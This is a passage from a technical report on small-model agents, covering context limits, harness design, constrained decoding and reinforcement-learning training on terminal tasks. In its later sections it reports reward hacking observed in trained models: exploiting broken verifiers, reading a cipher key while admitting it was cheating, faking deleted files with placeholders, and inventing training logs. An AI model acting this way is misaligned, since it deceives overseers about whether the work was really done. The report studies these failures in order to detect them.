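But extra courses mean extra work as well as extra text, so the drop isn't all due to context length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the two by comparing ordinary runs with runs that had text added or their history compressed. In ordinary runs, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Adding text lowered success somewhat but didn't make it fall faster as steps increased. Compressing the history did make it fall faster, with each doubling multiplying the odds by 0.50. At those rates, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on 61% of 32-step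 tasks with the ordinary history and 36% with the compressed one.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) supports the view that the number of steps matters more than context length. Across nine models, average success fell from 83.4% on the shallowest software tasks to 23.1% on the deepest. Context length grew mostly over the first half of that range, but success kept falling after context had nearly stopped growing. Among runs with similar context lengths, those on deeper tasks still failed more often.

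For a consumer-GPU model, the most useful experiment is by Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, who gave a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three window sizes. In one configuration, the model saw its full history and the run ended when the window filled. In the other, the harness trimmed the middle out of older tool results once the window was half full, always leaving the newest four intact:

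| Window | Solved with full history | Solved with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Trimming recovered about half of what the model lost by having the smallest window. Some of that gain may have come from other features of the configuration, which also interrupted loops and caught a few predictable command errors. At the same small window, the configuration raised Qwen3.8 from 32 solved tasks to 54 and Devstral from 22 to 53. Each attempt was limited to eight minutes, so these results are weak evidence of which model would do best with more time.

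Lewis's result is consistent with the finding that compression hurts. Compression loses some old output, but that is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise have to stop work. It helps little when the window still has room, and the largest window in Lewis's test was effectively unlimited for these tasks.

### Whether summarising closes the gap

On current evidence, it doesn't. Zeng and colleagues tried several methods on LOCA-bench at 128,000 tokens:

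| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Summarise | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Write code that calls the tools | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, and the changes from summarising are within the margin of error. The test of summarising was also weak for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the harness summarised only after 200,000 tokens and their runs averaged fewer. Notes helped the two closed models and possibly hurt the open one, perhaps because using notes well takes skill. Writing code helped all three. A script can search every page of a shop's catalogue and return only the matches, so most of the text never enters the context.

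These scores date from February 2026, and the best systems have since scored much higher. *Context as an Environment* (2026) reports 86.7% at 256,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-Max in a harness that manages context through code. That model is much too large for a gaming PC, and without a run in an ordinary harness for comparison, it's unclear how much managing context this way contributed to the score.

Training a small model to divide up its reading looks more promising. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, taught Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to read a long text in pieces and call fresh copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG-synth, which tests combining information from across a long text, the trained model matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. However, GPT-5.4 had to read each document in one go, and it might also have done better if it could split up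 the reading. The documents also stayed the same while the model read them, so the result may not carry over to tasks such as repairing a server, where the state changes as the model works.

Frontier models benefit from fresh contexts too. In *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the harness stored every candidate solution and its score, then started each agent with an empty conversation and only the facts it needed. On a code-optimisation task, GPT-5.5 with this setup matched the strongest competing system's final result using 93% fewer tokens. Larger context windows still have some value. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, although it could keep notes in files in both cases.

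A self-maintaining agent would depend heavily on its records. At 3,000 tokens per step, 10,000 steps over about a month come to 30 million tokens, enough to fill a 100,000-token window 300 times. If each new summary has a 99% chance of preserving a particular fact, its chance of surviving 300 summaries is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A file that lists the working driver version and the location of the backup avoids this loss if the harness shows it to the model at the start of every repair and the agent updates it after each change.

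## What harness design and constrained decoding add

Besides managing a small model's context, a harness can prevent malformed tool calls, block a command that the model keeps repeating, and keep a run from ending before the required files exist. Qwen3.6-27B's score on one terminal benchmark differed by 18 points between two harnesses. These features work best against mechanical failures and help much less when the model can't do the hard part of a task.

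### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server picks one according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before the pick, so the server can only choose ones that keep the output in a fixed format.

Suppose a harness offers three tools, called read_file, edit_file and run_command. Each has a schema, which lists the arguments it takes and their types. The agent needs to read a file, so the model should write:

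`{"tool": "read_file", "path": "dates.py"}`

Before the model starts, the server turns the schemas into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. This grammar requires the opening text, one of the three tool names, that tool's arguments and a closing bracket. At each position, the server then:

1. finds the tokens that the grammar allows next
2. sets the probability of every other token to zero
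3. scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1
4. picks a token, adds it to the output and moves to the next position

Suppose the model has written `{"tool": "` and, to keep the example simple, each tool name is a single token:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| read_file | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| open_file | 0.20 | 0 |
| edit_file | 0.12 | 0.15 |
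| run_command | 0.08 | 0.10 |

There is no tool called open_file, so without the filter one call in five would fail here. The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.80, and dividing each probability by 0.80 gives the last column.

If 99% of an agent's calls are valid, the chance that 200 calls in a row are all valid is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A harness that stopped at the first bad call would therefore cut short about 87% of 200-call runs. Most harnesses continue after a bad call, so the agent would waste only about two steps in 200.

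The filter can't ensure that a call is the right one. The grammar accepts any text as a path, so the model can still write `dates_old.py` and read the wrong file. A stricter grammar could allow only the paths of existing files, but the model could still choose the wrong one for the task.

In practice, constrained decoding doesn't always guarantee even a valid format. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that it improved a 3B Llama model on every task tested, but in most cases some outputs were still invalid. One possible reason is that a model can reach its length limit before closing the last bracket.

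### Whether the filter makes models less accurate

In theory, it shouldn't. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that filtering can't lower the chance of a correct answer that the grammar allows:

chance with the filter = chance without it ÷ Z

Z is the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each position of the correct answer. It is never more than 1, so the chance of the correct answer stays the same or rises, as it did for read_file above. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same, and that there is only one correct wording.

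Experiments on small models have still found losses. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, reported the largest. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. When the prompt merely asked for the right format, 91.5% of the calls were correct. When the format was enforced, only 48.0% were, though every call was valid in both cases. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept without raising an error.

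For larger models the losses are mostly smaller, but researchers disagree about their cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by only another 1.6. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, by contrast, asking for JSON had little effect on accuracy on school mathematics problems, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

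Both studies ran their main comparisons with the models' separate reasoning turned off. A model that has to work out a problem while filling in a form has less room to reason, whichever part of the process is responsible. The remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the filter only to the final answer or tool call. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used a particular token to switch the filter on, which added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. When they compared filtered and unfiltered answers with the same prompt and format, the filter generally helped. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 86.8% to 89.9% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of words.

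Current small models already reason before each tool call by default, so the filter should cost them little if the server applies it only to the call. It may not gain them much either, because malformed calls have become less common. No one seems to have run a current 27B model through long agent tasks with the filter on and off. (Large models can lose accuracy too. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on AIME, the mathematics competition, when it had to give structured output.)

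Constrained decoding that makes it too hard for the model to decline could harm an agent more than losing a few points of accuracy. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) restricted Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to a list of ten tool names plus "None". The smallest model, answering in one line, chose the right English-language tool 43% of the time with the restriction and 16.5% without it. But when no tool fitted, the restriction often made the models decline less reliably. Qwen3-4B's correct refusals in English fell from 57% to 48%, and the largest drop for any model was 29.5 points. One likely reason is that a model can decline in many different wordings, and the restriction allows only one. An agent whose harness requires a tool call on every turn would at least need a tool for reporting that it is stuck.

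The other mistake is to enforce a schema for an agent's final answer while it still needs to call tools, which can stop tool use altogether. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open-weight models stopped calling tools because the server applied the answer's grammar from the first token, and that grammar didn't allow the marker that opens a tool call. The agents gave answers that fit the schema without looking anything up. Letting the model use its tools first and enforcing the schema in a second pass fixed the problem.

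### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 depending on the harness. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* lists those scores and adds single runs of Qwen3.6-27B in three harnesses. The table also includes zhiyuanhusf's run of the Qwen model under default limits:

| Harness | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
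| Codex CLI | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| OpenHands | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Terminus 2 | 35.2% | about 45.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 33.9% | – |
| Pi | – | 42.7% |

The small model did worst with the harnesses that GPT-5 did best with. It did much better with Pi, which has only four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. Its lowest result was with OpenHands, even though that run used 8-bit weights and the Pi and Codex runs used 4-bit ones. Compatibility problems probably explain some of the difference, since the Codex run had the setup faults described earlier.

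A single tool can greatly change an agent's score. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to reproduce Qwen3.6-27B's 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. An agent that could only run shell commands scored about 28%. After the developer added a tool for replacing text in a file, it scored 50.7%.

The widest comparison of interfaces comes from Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They set 729 office tasks on three business platforms, such as creating a support ticket or updating an order. One agent had a terminal, in which it wrote its own requests to each platform's programming interface (API). Another used the website through a browser. A third had a fixed set of tools from publicly available software, with 83 tools on one platform, 81 on another and 7 on the last:

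| Model | Terminal | Web interface | Predefined tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.5% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.1% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 68.9% | 37.1% |

Predefined tools did badly partly because 285 of the 729 tasks required something that no tool could do. That also explains why Qwen3.6-27B came within 6 points of Gemini with the tools, since neither model could complete those tasks. On tasks that were possible with every interface, Gemini still did better through the terminal (78.3%) than with the tools (56.8%), because many tools exposed only some of the fields that a task required.

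Bechard and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single tool that could send any request to the platform, with no terminal or files. With this tool, the model completed 73.5% of tasks, compared with 72.7% through the terminal and 32.9% with the predefined tools, so the terminal itself was not the main advantage. They didn't try this with the small models.

The choice between terminal and browser matters more for a small model than for a frontier model. Qwen3.6-27B trails Gemini by 34 points in the browser but by 23 in the terminal, and its terminal tasks cost less than a third as much as its browser tasks.

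### The report of 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified

In a post on Qwen's Hugging Face page, an independent researcher who uses the name mrguo6221 reported that Qwen3.6-27B had solved 90.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a harness. Qwen reports 77.2% for the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's published score is 79.6%.

The researcher ran Qwen's 8-bit weights, without further training, on 12 RTX 4090 cards modified to hold 48 GB each. The post recommends at least four such cards for repeating the test, which is more than this report's limit of one or two. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. A proxy program with about 47,000 lines of code translated between Claude Code and the model.

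Extra attempts added little to the score. The agent solved 440 of the 500 tasks (88.0%) with one attempt at each. The researcher then reran 13 tasks on which the software had crashed, and six of them succeeded. Re-evaluating four more tasks with access to a real website added the last four successes, for a total of 450.

The proxy is the larger problem, because its code is not public. It could, for example, sample several answers at every step and choose the best, and the run would still count as one attempt per task. The researcher replaced Claude Code with Qwen Code, got 87.4%, and argued that this addressed the worry about benchmark-specific tricks. But both runs used the same proxy, so a trick inside it would have helped both. According to the post, the result also took three months. If the researcher used the same 500 tasks to improve the proxy during that time, the score would overstate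 how well the proxy works on new tasks.

The agent's patches and the official test reports are public, so outsiders can confirm that the patches pass. They can't check how the agent produced them, because the researcher offers the source code only to SWE-bench's official reviewers, and nobody appears to have reproduced the result. Sukhareva is also sceptical, because developers who use the model don't describe it as close to the frontier. The gain is 22 points over the researcher's own baseline of 67.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, but 13 points over Qwen's figure of 77.2%, which is the safer number to use until someone else runs the proxy.

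### Forced checks, loop detection and fixed workflows

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, measured some of these aids separately. They ran five harnesses on 18 tasks that each had to leave particular files on disk, using models small enough for an 8 GB graphics card. One of the harnesses, Mingbird, is their own and is designed for small models. A score of 1 means that every file was complete and correct:

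| Harness | 0.75B model | 1.9B model | 3.7B model | 4.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Wang and Huang also wrote the task suite, which may favour their harness, Mingbird. Scores for the smallest model were unstable. Mingbird first scored 0.66 with it, then 0.50 and 0.43 in two repeat runs. Still, Mingbird's lead over most of the other harnesses is too large to be due to chance.

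The researchers had expected Mingbird's lead to come from forced checks. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird runs six checks, including whether the promised files exist and whether the model has done any work. Turning all six off lowered the score by 0.08 for the 0.75B model and 0.12 for the 1.9B model, and barely changed the scores of the two larger models. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

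Loop detection mattered much more. A harness can detect a loop by recording each action with its result and counting repeats. Mingbird has a rule that blocks repeated calls, and removing that rule alone lowered the 0.75B model's score by 0.41 and left 8 of the 18 tasks with no files. Wang and Huang tested this only on their smallest model, and a 27B model would probably gain less. Blocking may also work better than warning. Han's web agent, which ran on a frontier model, kept clicking even after it received messages that its clicks had changed nothing.

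A detector that counts tool calls would miss some loops, such as the half-hour one Ellis described, in which Qwen3.6-27B kept repeating suggestions in its own text. Catching that loop would take a check for repeated text or a limit on reply length.

Wang and Huang also found that 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and that 85 of those 127 ended normally, with no error code. A program supervising an unattended agent would have counted all 85 as successes if it checked only for a clean exit.

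A small model's review of its own steps is a poor substitute for running a test. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed step and could replace it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. Even with written guidance, it scored 12 points lower with the reviewer than with a harness made of ordinary code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher with the reviewer than with the code.

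A fixed workflow sets the order of steps in advance, so the model has fewer decisions to make. This helped weaker models in the past. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 38.8% on a software benchmark in Agentless, a deliberately narrow workflow, and 23.2% in the more open-ended SWE-agent. Newer models seem to need it less. In a test on banking rules from *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models including Gemma 4 31B averaged 90.5% with a fixed sequence of steps and 88.8% when they chose their own tools. A fixed workflow also requires someone to know the steps beforehand, which is realistic for restarting a server after an update but much less so for fixing an unfamiliar driver conflict.

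Dividing the work helps if the parts suit the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added one aid at a time to mini-SWE-agent and had two large models rebuild whole programs from scratch:

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
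| Condensing the history | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |

General-purpose sub-agents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores. The useful ones had narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. The study doesn't cover whether a small model would benefit more from narrow jobs or be worse at handing them out.

### Whether a good harness narrows the gap

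How much a harness narrows the gap between small and frontier models depends on the task, and on long-context reasoning it helps a great deal. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% when it had to answer directly from a very long input, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. With the best harness for each, Qwen3.8-27B scored 38.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68%, which cut the gap from 60 points to about 30. Qwen3.8-27B started from zero, though, so almost any help would have narrowed the gap.

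The same pattern appears in bug repair, but is weaker. Hu and colleagues tested ten models, all too large for a gaming card, in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which has more features. On SWE-bench Pro, the weakest Qwen model scored about 6 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and the strongest scored 2.7 points higher. But OpenCode hardly helped the weakest or the strongest DeepSeek model and helped those in between most, perhaps because a model needs some ability before it can use a complicated harness.

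The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. When the same models had to write a whole program or navigate an unfamiliar code repository on their own, only the stronger ones consistently did better in OpenCode. Wang and Huang cite a similar result from a study by Starace, in which the most capable model gained the most from the harness on the harder questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness.

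In Wang and Huang's data, Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrank from 0.46 with the 0.75B model to 0.07 with the 4.7B model, mainly because Pi improved quickly as model size increased. Mingbird's lead over the worst harness didn't shrink. Wang and Huang conclude that four model sizes are too few to show a trend.

These results are consistent with each other if harnesses mainly remove mechanical obstacles. Small models run into more of these obstacles, so they gain more on tasks that are otherwise easy, which probably include much of server maintenance. On harder tasks, a frontier model can use sub-agents and extra tools that may only confuse a small one.

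Tuning a harness can also make an agent worse at harder problems while raising its average success on a single attempt, as *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found in one case. For example, tuning a harness on routine server repairs could improve the average but leave the agent less able to handle a rare fault that would take it offline permanently. Testing the harness separately on rare, difficult faults would show whether that had happened.

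## Training small models by trial and error in agent environments

Training can remove some of the weaknesses that a harness can work around. Developers now let small models practise on thousands of terminal, coding and web tasks, reinforcing whatever works. This has raised the Terminal-Bench scores of 4B and 9B models by 9 to 15 points. It has helped much less with the best 27B model that researchers have tried it on, probably because Qwen had already trained that model similarly.

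### One round of training

Reinforcement learning for agents starts with a large set of tasks that a program can check. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how Qwen made such tasks for software by inserting bugs into working open-source code. Qwen kept a bug only if it made the project's existing tests fail and undoing it fixed the failure. This produced about 800,000 tasks, each with its own verifier.

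A round of training then has four steps:

1. The training program picks some tasks and starts several copies of each task's container.
2. The model attempts each task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. The verifier scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

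The updated model makes the next round's attempts, and a full run has hundreds of rounds.

Most recipes decide what counts as "better" by comparing attempts at the same task. The result is called the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. The program applies that advantage to every token the model wrote during the attempt and ignores the tokens that came from the terminal. It also limits how much a single round can change the model. With the settings in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the program stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28%, or down once it has fallen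 by 20%.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives surprising results extra weight. A single success in eight attempts earns +2.65, while seven successes earn only +0.38 each. Some teams skip the division. Ai2's *tmax 2b*, the download page for one of the models discussed below, specifies only subtracting the mean, so two successes in eight attempts would earn +0.75 each.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 8 contains at least one success only 8% of the time (1 − 0.99^8). A group of 32 raises that to about 27% but requires four times as many attempts.

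### Worked solutions first

Weak models therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Yao and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, which averaged 5.7% on four terminal benchmarks. Imitation raised the average to 12.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.4%. When they used reinforcement learning without imitation, the model ended up worse than when it first imitated any of the three sets of worked solutions they tried.

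Variety in the worked solutions also mattered. The model scored about the same after imitating either of two sets of about 13,600 solutions, one narrow and one varied. After reinforcement learning, the model that had seen the varied set scored much higher, presumably because it had more skills that reinforcement learning could build on.

Imitating worked solutions can make a stronger model worse. When Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a large collection of worked solutions, many from weaker models, its score on Terminal-Bench Lite fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. The same collection raised the older Qwen3-8B's score from 7.3% to 16.4%. They trained their Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models by reinforcement learning alone.

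### Gains at different sizes

Early projects such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and DeepSWE (a trained model, unrelated to the benchmark of that name) showed that this kind of training worked for fixing bugs in Python projects. The Tmax models, which Ivison and colleagues trained on 13,565 synthetic terminal tasks, are the best-documented recent example. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite, before | After | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before | After |
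|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6% | 54.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2% | 77.4% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The gains on the Lite version are slightly inflated because Ivison and colleagues saved each model every 100 rounds and reported results for the copy that scored highest on that benchmark.

The 27B model gained 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well within the margin of error. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it gained 2.2 points, from 42.7% to 44.9%, while the 9B model gained 12, from 21.0% to 33.0%. Commentary on the paper's first version, such as *Don't Just Look at 42.7%*, gives gains of 3.1 points for the 27B and 6.1 for the 9B. The 9B's gain has since doubled, but the team both repaired its training tasks and changed its set-up between versions of the paper, so it's hard to say which change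 was responsible.

Ivison and colleagues think the 27B gained little because Qwen3.6 was already so much better than Qwen3.5. A public recipe can add a lot to a model with little prior training as an agent, but it adds little if the developer has already done plenty of that training. Using a newer base model also improved results more than the recipe did. The 9B trained with the recipe is still 14 points behind the 27B without it, though the 27B's size accounts for part of that gap.

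Each round of Tmax training used 8 tasks with 32 attempts at each, so 500 rounds took at least 128,000 attempts of up to 64 commands. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the containers for one 9B run would cost about $3,150 on a commercial service, or about 2.5 cents per attempt. The training also used eight servers of H100 data-centre GPUs for one to two days, which probably cost more than the containers. Yao and colleagues used less compute, training their 8B model for about 60 hours on one server with eight H200s.

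A self-maintaining agent on a gaming PC could not train itself this way on its own hardware, but it could perhaps write the tasks, since making a task can be easier than solving it. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B generate, check and repair 3,100 tasks, then trained the same model on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose to 27.3%, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from the main set.

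Web agents have gained even more. As described earlier, practice on live websites more than doubled the score of Yang and colleagues' 4B model.

### A 4B model that runs commands for a larger one

A small model can also learn one narrow job. In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang trained Qwen3-4B as a sub-agent that runs terminal commands for a larger coding agent. The sub-agent reads the long build logs and test results and reports the relevant parts. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a judge model scored each attempt against a list of criteria, because the quality of a report on a failed build is hard to check with a test.

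Using this sub-agent cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% without lowering its performance on SWE-bench Pro or a private benchmark of C# projects. The 4B model matched and often beat frontier models doing the same job, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The main agents in these tests were frontier models, which still did the planning. The result is therefore little evidence of what a 4B model could do alone, but it suggests that pairing one with a larger model would be sensible on a home machine. A 4B model takes about 2 GB at 4 bits, so it could share a 24 GB card with a 27B model. The 27B model would have less memory for context, but it would also need less context because it would no longer have to read the logs.

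### Credit for one good step

An attempt may succeed because of one good decision at step 12, yet five wasted steps later on get the same +1.73 as that decision. In a failed attempt, 50 sensible steps before the mistake that caused the failure all get −0.58. Good steps appear more often in successes, so these scoring errors roughly cancel out over many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts, and the number is already large.

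In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) narrowed the comparison between attempts by starting some of them partway through a task. When an attempt failed, they saved the container as the model had left it and later started 16 new attempts from that state. The model's context still held the failed history, along with a note that the previous attempt had failed. Because all 16 attempts shared the same past, any difference in their scores had to come from what the model did next. These recovery groups made up a fifth of each round.

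Another approach is to penalize or reward particular steps. Yao and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of any turn whose command and output both closely matched an earlier turn. This made the model repeat itself less and raised its benchmark scores. They also rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing. It checked more often, but its scores didn't improve, perhaps because many of the checks were too weak to catch anything.

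When tasks last many hours, running the attempts becomes the bottleneck in training. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model, too large for a gaming card, to reproduce the results of research papers, which can take an agent 12 hours. They cut each long worked solution into overlapping pieces that fitted the model's context, and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. During reinforcement learning, they began with short time limits and lengthened them in stages.

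Imitating the split solutions raised the model's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of this kind of work, from 38.6 to 55.9, and reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from copying a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 69.8. The average attempt also grew from 115 turns to 733 after the imitation stage. Trial and error may contribute less on tasks this long because each attempt is slow and yields only one score.

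### Slow machines and broken tasks

Unreliable infrastructure can ruin a training run as well as delay it. Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 rounds, with the model getting worse. One cause was small numerical differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the weights. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision reduced these differences. The containers also mattered more than they expected, and fixing faults there could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 rounds to train smoothly to 1,000.

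Models also learn nothing from many attempts. The 9B model failed every attempt at roughly 40% of the Tmax tasks it tried. Tasks that are too easy waste just as many attempts. On an older set called Endless Terminals, the model eventually passed every attempt at so many tasks that each round needed seven times the minimum number of attempts.

A more serious problem is that most synthetic tasks are flawed. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to audit the original Tmax tasks, and it flagged more than 60% of them. The most common fault, found in 40% of tasks, was a verifier that an incorrect solution could pass. Ivison and colleagues later audited the same collection with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was stricter and rated only 7.7% of the tasks clean.

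Some faults reward incorrect solutions. In one task, the model had to write a replacement for a program that compares version numbers, and the verifier checked whether the two programs' outputs matched. The original was broken and always returned yes. The model detected this, wrote a program that always returns yes, and got full marks. Faults can also make correct work fail. In one case, the verifier's expected answer was 0.664815 but the formula gives 0.664799, so an attempt that followed the formula correctly scored zero.

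Combining the GPT-5.4 audit with a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B on 13 different task sets, suggests how much this matters:

| Training tasks | Judged clean by GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 21.2% |
| Tmax, before repair | 35.8% | 27.3% |
| Tmax, after repair | – | 29.6% |

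Training on the set with the fewest clean tasks made the model worse. The sets also differ in size and subject, so faults are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The two Tmax rows are a fairer comparison, and the repairs added only 2.3 points there. Training evidently works even when most of the tasks have some fault, as long as the verifier is right often enough.

Instead of repairing bad tasks, Yao and colleagues filtered them out, keeping about 3,500 of the original Tmax tasks. Models trained on these improved about twice as much on Terminal-Bench Lite as the first Tmax models, which were trained on the full set, and 30% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

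### Passing the check without doing the task

Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including reward hacking, which means passing the check without doing the task. In another of the faulty Tmax tasks, the model had to produce an answer with a C++ program. Its program kept timing out, so the model calculated the answer in Python and saved it where the C++ program should have. The verifier confirmed that a C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, and gave full marks.

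Partial credit can also encourage a model to pass the easy tests and declare the task finished. Yao and colleagues gave partial reward for passing only some of a task's tests. A model that had imitated a narrow set of solutions learned this shortcut, and its scores rose on the training tasks but fell on outside benchmarks. A model that had imitated a varied set improved on both, perhaps because it could solve more of the tasks without this shortcut.

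Hacking can persist after training. Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases when they tested the trained 9B model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the key from the cipher's own code. It wrote in its reasoning, "My current solution cheats by accessing feal_key directly", but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. An earlier version of the model had built a fake copy of Caffe, a machine-learning program, with invented training logs.

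All of these attempts scored zero on the benchmark, so they didn't inflate the model's score. They are still worrying for unattended work, because with placeholders present, a check that only tests whether the files exist won't detect the loss.

### Whether the gains carry over

A model could simply learn the habits of the harness it trained in. Two teams tested this by running the same 9B base model in four harnesses before and after training. Ivison and colleagues used Terminal-Bench Lite, and Xie and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.0:

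| Harness | Tmax-9B, before | After | ReTerm-9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.2% | 34.8% |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 19.1% | 25.8% |
| Terminus 2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 22.5% | 32.6% |

In both studies, models gained between about half and 85% as much in an unfamiliar harness as in the familiar one. Qwen saw much weaker transfer when it trained models on recorded runs from different harnesses. For example, training on OpenHands runs helped little in SWE-agent. This may be because imitating recorded runs fixes the format of each action, while the other two teams' reinforcement learning mostly rewarded the outcome.

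The gains also carry over to other kinds of tasks. Training on terminal tasks raised ReTerm-9B from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 37.8% to 48.8% on a spreadsheet benchmark. It helped less on Aider Polyglot, a set of hard programming exercises (17.3% to 20.4%). Both teams' models also scored 93.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Part of that improvement comes from better tool use, since Tmax-9B had learned to solve geometry problems using the terminal.

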